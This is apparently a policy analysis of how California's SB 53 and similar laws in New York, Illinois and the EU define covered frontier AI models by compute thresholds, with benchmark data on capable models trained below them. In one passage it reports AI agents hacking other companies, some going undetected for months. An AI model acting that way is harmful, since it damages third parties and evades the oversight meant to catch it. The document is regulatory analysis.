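After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) has a section on thresholds.

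The group explained that a threshold can depend on the developer's size, the cost of building a model (including training compute), the model's test results, or its impact, such as how many people use it. The group's default rule was to match the measure to the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue, and one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities can use tests of those abilities. The equivalence clause only partly followed that rule, since it was based on what a model could do but not on the specific abilities behind the harms in the bill.

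The group concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". Better algorithms may force lawmakers to update a compute threshold very often, and compute does not reflect how widely people will use a model. Developers were also shifting compute from training models to running them, and the compute behind a model trained on another model's output is hard to count. The group thought compute might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

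It found tests of risk promising but doubted that anyone yet knew which tests to trust. Developers also can't test a model until it exists, which is too late for duties that begin before training. SB 1047's equivalence clause tried to avoid that problem by relying on a forecast. The problem is smaller under SB 53 because a developer publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, and by then it can run the tests.

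The group also warned that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may do nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which are exempt and which are breaking the law. It cited earlier AI policy in New York as an example. The warning applies to the equivalence clause, under which a developer would have decided by itself whether the law covered it, using forecasts that nobody else had seen.

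The group wanted lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's value or replace its metric. SB 1047's agency could change only the value, and the cost test made that power mostly useless. More than 60 people and organizations commented on the group's draft, and many stressed that thresholds must change over time. Those who discussed compute all acknowledged that it had serious flaws, but they disagreed about whether to keep it.

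### How SB 53 lost its rulemaker

SB 53 came close to following this advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, describes a draft that regulated "large developers", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined the term each year by regulation. The committee expected that a new definition could use a model's capabilities or a developer's financial resources, and not only compute, so the Attorney General could have changed the metric.

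However, the Attorney General could not have used that power to restore the equivalence clause, because any new definition had to be limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required the Attorney General to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose how to manage the risk. Only a new law could then cover those developers, whom the equivalence clause would have reached as training methods improved.

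The July draft did cover some small models another way, by extending a large developer's duties to its foundation models in general. A company that had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would also have had to publish a transparency report for a new 10^24 FLOP model. It could have left harmless models out of its safety protocol, but it would have had to explain how it chose them. A start-up releasing an identical 10^24 FLOP model would have had no duties. This rule was much easier to apply than the equivalence clause because it didn't require comparing models, but it depended on who made the model, not on what it could do.

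At the July hearing, the committee proposed adding a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a large developer. The working group had warned against using the usual measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models (its example was the Chinese company DeepSeek) and large companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI.

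On September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, the Legislature narrowed it again. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition and had the Department of Technology advise the Legislature instead. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, even those made by a covered company. The revenue threshold rose to $500 million but now determined only how many duties a frontier developer had. That partly addresses the working group's concern, because a small company that trains a frontier model still has some duties.

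The law keeps a little of the broader July coverage. Its whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models rather than frontier models, so it protects a safety employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models. The law also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

### The definition as enacted

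The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other training. It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

The definition contains no benchmarks, no expected performance and no comparison with another model. Neither the equivalence clause nor the cost test came back.

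Adding up the stages settles whether a model is over the threshold, but leaves some doubt about who is responsible for it. The duties fall on a frontier developer, meaning a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP itself. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report about it.

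The text could also be read to mean that the second company used the whole 1.1 × 10^26. The developer's computing must meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those include the rule that adds the stages together. A start-up that lightly fine-tuned any open model above the threshold would then become a frontier developer. The Legislature is very unlikely to have wanted this, since its findings refer to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording, because "frontier developer" is one of the terms it must review.

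### The annual report, step by step

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and developments relevant to the law's purposes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must then recommend whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. The department reports its recommendations to the Legislature.

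The section lets the department recommend changes in its report but not issue regulations. A definition changes only if the Legislature passes a bill and the Governor signs it or lets it become law. The Legislature can also change the definitions without a recommendation, or against one.

| Version | Who makes the change | What can change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March to June 2024 | Nobody; the clause adjusts by itself | The compute needed to match the standard | Performance at the 2024 reference level |
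| SB 1047, final text | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Two compute thresholds | Models with a significant risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | The definition of a large developer, including its metric | Well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 53, enacted | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Anything | Models and developers at the frontier |

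The Legislature can replace compute with any metric, which SB 1047's agency could not do, but it acts more slowly than the agency could have. A bill based on a recommendation delivered on January 1, 2027, would ordinarily pass later that year and take effect on January 1, 2028. SB 53 itself took about a year from its introduction to its effective date. If training efficiency doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, between the recommendation and the effective date. The Legislature could allow for this growth by choosing a threshold that suits the year in which the law takes effect.

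The definition's target has also changed, which matters at least as much as who decides. The equivalence clause held the law to a fixed level of performance, while SB 53's review follows the frontier. When the leading developers use more compute, the department has a reason to recommend a higher threshold, so that the law does not burden companies that have fallen behind. Models at the 2024 level should then eventually fall outside the law, whatever they can do. SB 1047's agency had to consider the risk of critical harm, which could have justified a change in either direction.

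The department may still recommend a lower threshold. It would have good grounds to do so if a leading developer trained one of the best models in the world with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, because the definition would then not cover a model at the frontier. Its grounds would be weaker if a start-up used the same amount of compute to reach the frontier of two years earlier. The legislative findings leave that case to future legislation.

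### Testing the 2024 clause against the department's criteria

In making its recommendations, the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations. It must also consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The remaining criteria, which closely follow the working group's practical tests, are how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Nobody drafted the equivalence clause with this list in mind, but the list is a fair way to judge such a clause if someone proposes it again.

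The federal criterion is the only one that can bind the department. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendations with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Trump's June 2026 order, which relies on classified cyber tests, is probably not a "law or regulation", but the department can weigh it as guidance. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047's equivalence clause went beyond the plain compute threshold in Biden's executive order. Trump's order provides some precedent for a capability test, but it is a poor model for one that developers have to apply themselves, since they cannot look up classified benchmarks.

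Stakeholders criticized the clause, and even Mowshowitz, who defended it, wanted its wording fixed. But they were commenting on SB 1047, which imposed heavier duties than SB 53. A start-up that objected to shutdown capabilities and audits might mind a short transparency report much less.

In principle, the clause allowed an early determination, though not for a company whose forecast fell close to the 2024 reference level. One criterion in SB 53 is whether a developer can tell if the definition applies before beginning "to train or deploy" a model, so a test completed after training but before release would partly meet it. A new version of the clause could therefore use actual benchmark scores instead of forecasts, though the developer would learn the result only after training.

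Even with measured scores, somebody would have to choose and weight the benchmarks and work out the 2024 reference level. Most of this complexity would go away if the department did the work once and published the result for everyone. But SB 53 gives it no power to publish a binding list, so the Legislature would have to enact the list or delegate the choice.

The clause does best on the criterion of outside verification. Anyone with access to a released model can run benchmarks on it, an advantage over training compute that the working group also noted for risk tests. But this advantage belongs mainly to the February 2024 version, because under the March version an outsider would also have needed the compute records. Neither version would have helped an outsider verify a model that its developer used only internally.

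On balance, the criteria probably favor a plain count of operations. None of them directly measures how many dangerous models a definition misses. The department would consider that only under its general duty to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

According to the committee's September analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capability. A standard fixed at the 2024 level would still fit poorly with the instruction to follow the frontier, because by 2027 it would cover many models far less capable than the best ones. A standard that moved with the best current models, which is one reading of the February 2024 clause, would fit that instruction much better.

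### The first review, as of December 2026

The California Department of Technology opened an online form for comments on each of the three definitions. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organization, but the department said it would review only comments received before June 1, 2026. Under its notice, the department could publish the responses with the respondents' names.

Comments were due seven months before the report. The deadline also came before the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18 after revelations that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The department can consider those incidents, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but people who commented in the spring may not have known about them.

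California's register entry for *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report due every January 1 from 2027 to 2039. In August 2026, the entry showed no reports filed.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on November 10, 2026, lists which companies the policy should cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its writers include Cuéllar and the lead writer, Scott Singer, who also worked on the 2025 working group report. Dean Ball, the early critic of the equivalence clause, was on its advisory group. For California's next steps, the report's summary recommends better evaluation of models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research, but it doesn't mention a new compute threshold among them.

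Newsom's September order started a second review alongside the department's. It gave the Government Operations Agency, which would have set SB 1047's thresholds, until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The listed topics included auditors stationed inside large frontier developers, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of a critical safety incident. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The list was a minimum, but it did not include the definition of a frontier model or SB 1047's power to reset the thresholds.

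The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include state safety standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. Taken literally, "all AI companies" goes further than the equivalence clause would have, and it could make the threshold much less important. The announcement does not explain how a statute would define these companies, and a bill could easily limit the phrase to those that SB 53 already covers.

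These are proposals, and the 10^26 FLOP definition appears not to have changed in 2026. The announcement singles out two AI safety laws from September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* calls "effectively super-auditors", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor's descriptions of the two laws mention no change to SB 53's definitions. The laws could still affect the department's choice in later years, because an auditor with access to a developer's records could confirm its training compute, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of a FLOP threshold.

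Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's first report is also due in January, so the Legislature could take up the definitions and the new duties in one bill.

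## Capable models trained below the threshold, and how other laws reach them

Whether California's Legislature has a good reason to change SB 53's definition depends largely on how many capable models fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Enough data now exist to check this and to estimate roughly what the equivalence clause would have covered.

### The first models above 10^26 FLOP

No developer is known to have released a model above the threshold in 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first such model in its dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later. Epoch AI now estimates that training them took 3.5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, respectively.

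Epoch also rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks to compare models from different years, even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Grok 3 scores 139.1 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6.

Grok 3 is a poor stand-in for the 2024 reference level because it came out seven weeks after the year ended and used three and a half times as much compute as the clause's comparison model. Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much the extra compute raised Grok 3's score, since Meta trained all three sizes with similar methods. Their scores rise by 9.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the largest, but by only 5.2 from the middle one to the largest. At those rates, 3.5 times as much compute adds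 3 to 5 points. Subtracting that from Grok 3's score puts the reference level at 134 to 136.

Other developers had better methods in 2024, however, and Mowshowitz read the clause as referring to what a state-of-the-art run would have achieved. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, scores 133.0 and was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Thirty times as much compute would raise that score to between 141 and 147 at the Llama rates. OpenAI's o1, also from December 2024, scores 142.7, though nobody outside the company knows its training compute.

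The reference level could therefore have been anywhere from 134 to 147, a range about two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Grok 3's 139 is a usable middle value as long as the conclusions also hold at 147.

### Matching Grok 3 with one percent of its compute

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 appeared. R1 scores 139.7, slightly more than Grok 3, and was trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of Grok 3's compute and 3.5 percent of the threshold. Many other capable models trained below the threshold have followed. Every model in this table except Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

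| Model (developer) | Released | Training compute, with Epoch's confidence label | Score | Confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 (confident) | 133.0 | 129.4–139.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 (confident) | 139.7 | 137.6–144.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 (likely) | 139.1 | 137.0–143.6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 (likely) | 137.6 | 135.3–143.0 |
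| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 (confident) | 140.4 | 137.1–145.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 (likely) | 145.0 | 141.9–151.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 (confident) | 140.6 | 135.5–146.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | 146.6 | 143.6–152.7 |
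| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 (likely) | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |

R1's lead over Grok 3 is too small to be meaningful, since their confidence ranges almost coincide. But V4-Pro's entire range is above Grok 3's. Even if the true training compute of every open-weight model in the table were ten times the estimate, all of them would still be under 10^26 FLOP.

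Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so the index may overstate these models' capabilities. This hardly matters for the clause, which compared benchmark performance, but it matters more for whether the models are as dangerous as Grok 3.

Raising the reference level only delays the first match. The first open-weight model with a known compute estimate to reach 143 is Qwen3-235B, in July 2025. The first to reach 147 is Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Each used less than 6 percent of the threshold compute.

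The mechanism critics described therefore worked much faster than the usual estimate implied. If efficiency had doubled every 8 months from the end of 2024, the trigger would not have fallen to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP until early 2028. Eight months after R1's release, when Newsom had already signed SB 53, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, still treated the problem as a future one. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it assumed a doubling time of 16 months and warned that a static threshold "will miss new models that are just as powerful".

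Some of this came from differences between developers rather than progress over time. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Meta's largest Llama 3.1 by four points with less than a tenth of the compute, and both came out in the second half of 2024. These differences within a single year were larger than a typical year's improvement. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout, which took 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than R1, and scores 130.5. The March text didn't specify whose methods counted, which is a serious defect because a forecast based on Meta's methods would have left R1 outside the clause, while one based on DeepSeek's own methods would probably have included it.

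The two readings soon converged. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all released models that score above 140 and took between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Models now commonly reached that level with about a twentieth of the threshold compute.

It may since have become even cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144.1. Its technical name indicates 35 billion weights, but only 3 billion are active for each token, and training compute depends on the active ones. The amount of training data isn't public, but if it was 40 trillion tokens, about three times the leaked figure for GPT-4, the training took 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At Clark's 2024 price, that would cost $500,000. The earlier projection for the 8-month doubling time did not reach that cost until the end of 2029.

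### Reasoning and distillation

R1 is V3 with further training that taught it to reason at length before answering. On Epoch's figures, this training added about 6 percent to V3's compute and raised its score by nearly 7 points. At the Llama rates, a developer would have needed 5 to 20 times as much compute to get the same gain by training a larger model.

Under the 2024 text, R1 would arguably have been a derivative model, so DeepSeek's duties would have depended on V3, which scores 133 and might have fallen just short of the reference level. R1 might therefore not have counted, even though it clearly matched Grok 3.

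Reasoning also moves computing from training to use. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for every token that it produces. Some of the benchmark runs behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score allowed it up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, and an answer of that length takes about 128 times as much computing as one of 500 tokens. For a model with 40 billion active weights, that comes to

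2 × (4 × 10^10) × 64,000 ≈ 5 × 10^15 operations.

A billion such answers would use more computing than DeepSeek spent training R1. SB 53 counts none of it.

Outsiders therefore can't reliably infer a model's training compute from its scores. Epoch uses this method for some models whose developers publish no details. When it checks the method on models with known compute, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For an earlier DeepSeek model, V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch doesn't use the method on reasoning models. Its estimates for well-known models can also cross the legal threshold when they are revised. An earlier list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about a sixth of the current figure and below the threshold.

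Distillation also widens the gap, because the student model benefits from computing that someone else paid for. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Distillation has an obvious appeal for companies with little hardware. Epoch notes that in one year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

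Counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data would not correct the student's total unless the law also counted the teacher's own training. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active weights writes a trillion tokens. That takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations, which would add 7 percent to a student's total of 3 × 10^24. Counting the teacher's training compute too would put almost every student of a frontier model over the threshold, including very weak ones.

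### How many models each rule would cover

The counts for December 2026 are rough because the leading developers no longer publish their training compute and Epoch has no estimate for most of their recent models.

| Rule | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause, with the reference level at 139 | At least 68, counting separately scored versions | At least 9 |
| SB 53's fixed threshold | Perhaps 10 to 30, counting separate training runs | About 5 |
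| 2024 cost test | Nearly the same as the fixed threshold | About 5 |

The first row counts the 68 models that Epoch had scored at 139 or higher by mid-2026. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A reference level of 135 would add France's Mistral to these developers. At least fifteen of the 68 models have compute estimates below 10^26 FLOP, and twelve of those are open-weight models with estimates below 10^25 FLOP.

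Only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 have current estimates above 10^26. Epoch calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that only "a handful" of models exceeded the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The true number is probably above a handful, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have very likely passed 10^26 without publishing it.

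The cost test adds little for now. At Clark's price, Grok 3 cost about $240 million to train and Grok 4 about $350 million, so both easily exceed the cost threshold. The two rules give different results only for models just over the compute threshold. Epoch once guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That much compute costs $104 million at Clark's price but only $88 million at the rental prices of October 2025.

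SB 53's threshold may also cover a developer's weaker model but not its stronger one. If Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, OpenAI's best model of August 2025 would not have been a frontier model under the law. GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier and scores 12 points lower, would have been.

So far, the four developers that the clause adds to the fixed threshold's probable five are all Chinese companies with large budgets. None is a Californian start-up or university, which critics feared the clause would cover. This is partly because Epoch concentrates on models that might be near the frontier and requires at least four benchmark results, so it could easily miss a small developer. If Alibaba can reach the reference level for about $500,000, other organizations can probably afford to as well, though they may lack the skill or a teacher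 model.

The number of covered models would also have kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The best models now far exceed the 2024 standard. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 27 points above Grok 3. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, scores 140.9, which is also above Grok 3.

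### The European Union's power to designate

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Many models already exceed the EU threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 will by the end of 2028. But all twelve of the open-weight models counted above were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

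Article 51 also lets the European Commission decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of high-impact models, whatever its training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and other evaluations, and how many businesses and people in the EU use the model. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

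The closest existing rule to California's clause is in the EU AI Act, but its standard rises as the best models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. R1 came within 3 points of o1 in January 2025, so it might have qualified then, although the duties on general-purpose models didn't begin until that August. An identical model released today would be far behind. V4-Pro trailed OpenAI's best model by nearly 12 points when it came out, so the Commission would have more trouble calling its capabilities equivalent and might have to rely on its number of users. California's equivalence clause would have covered both R1 and V4-Pro permanently.

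A provider whose model meets the compute presumption must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. A provider below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to guess whether officials will find its model equivalent, because they make the designation themselves. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold as algorithms improve, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes.

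### New York's distillation rule

New York took a narrower approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, enacted in 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the original definition covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, and models derived from them through "knowledge distillation". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that the distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute. The Act described distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

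Those last words are a small equivalence clause that uses an actual teacher model as the benchmark instead of a hypothetical 2024 model. A developer could compare its own model with the teacher directly. It would also know whether it had used a teacher, which an outsider normally would not.

The rule would still have missed most of the models in the table. At Clark's price, $5 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and only V4-Pro among the twelve open-weight models used more. At October 2026 rental prices, Kimi K2.5 would also have exceeded $5 million. The rule applied only if the teacher was above both of the Act's thresholds, so it excluded students of R1 and models that matched Grok 3 without a teacher.

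New York dropped the rule before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it applies from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53's definition, including the provision that counts later fine-tuning. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend changes to the law in yearly reports from 2028.

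Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

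### Who makes the decision

| Law | How it reaches a model below its compute threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March to June 2024 | The developer could expect it to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 | The developer, unless the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act | Its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models | The European Commission |
| RAISE Act, original version | The developer distilled it from a frontier model for over $5 million | The developer, subject to enforcement |
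| SB 53, final RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | It doesn't | Nobody; the developer only counts operations |

Under California's clause, a company could have decided that its model didn't match without any official learning of it. The final RAISE Act uses a simpler test, but it requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so the state will at least know which large companies consider themselves covered. Illinois's auditors may be able to check a company's operation count, but only once the company has accepted that the law applies to it.

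Trump's June 2026 order also lets an official, the director of the National Security Agency, decide which models are covered, and it sets no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring.

Official designation causes a delay that self-assessment avoids. SB 1047's duties began before training, when a company could still secure the model or decide not to release it. The Commission will usually have little evidence about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP until people are using it. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards then, but if the weights are public, a designation can't affect copies people have already downloaded.
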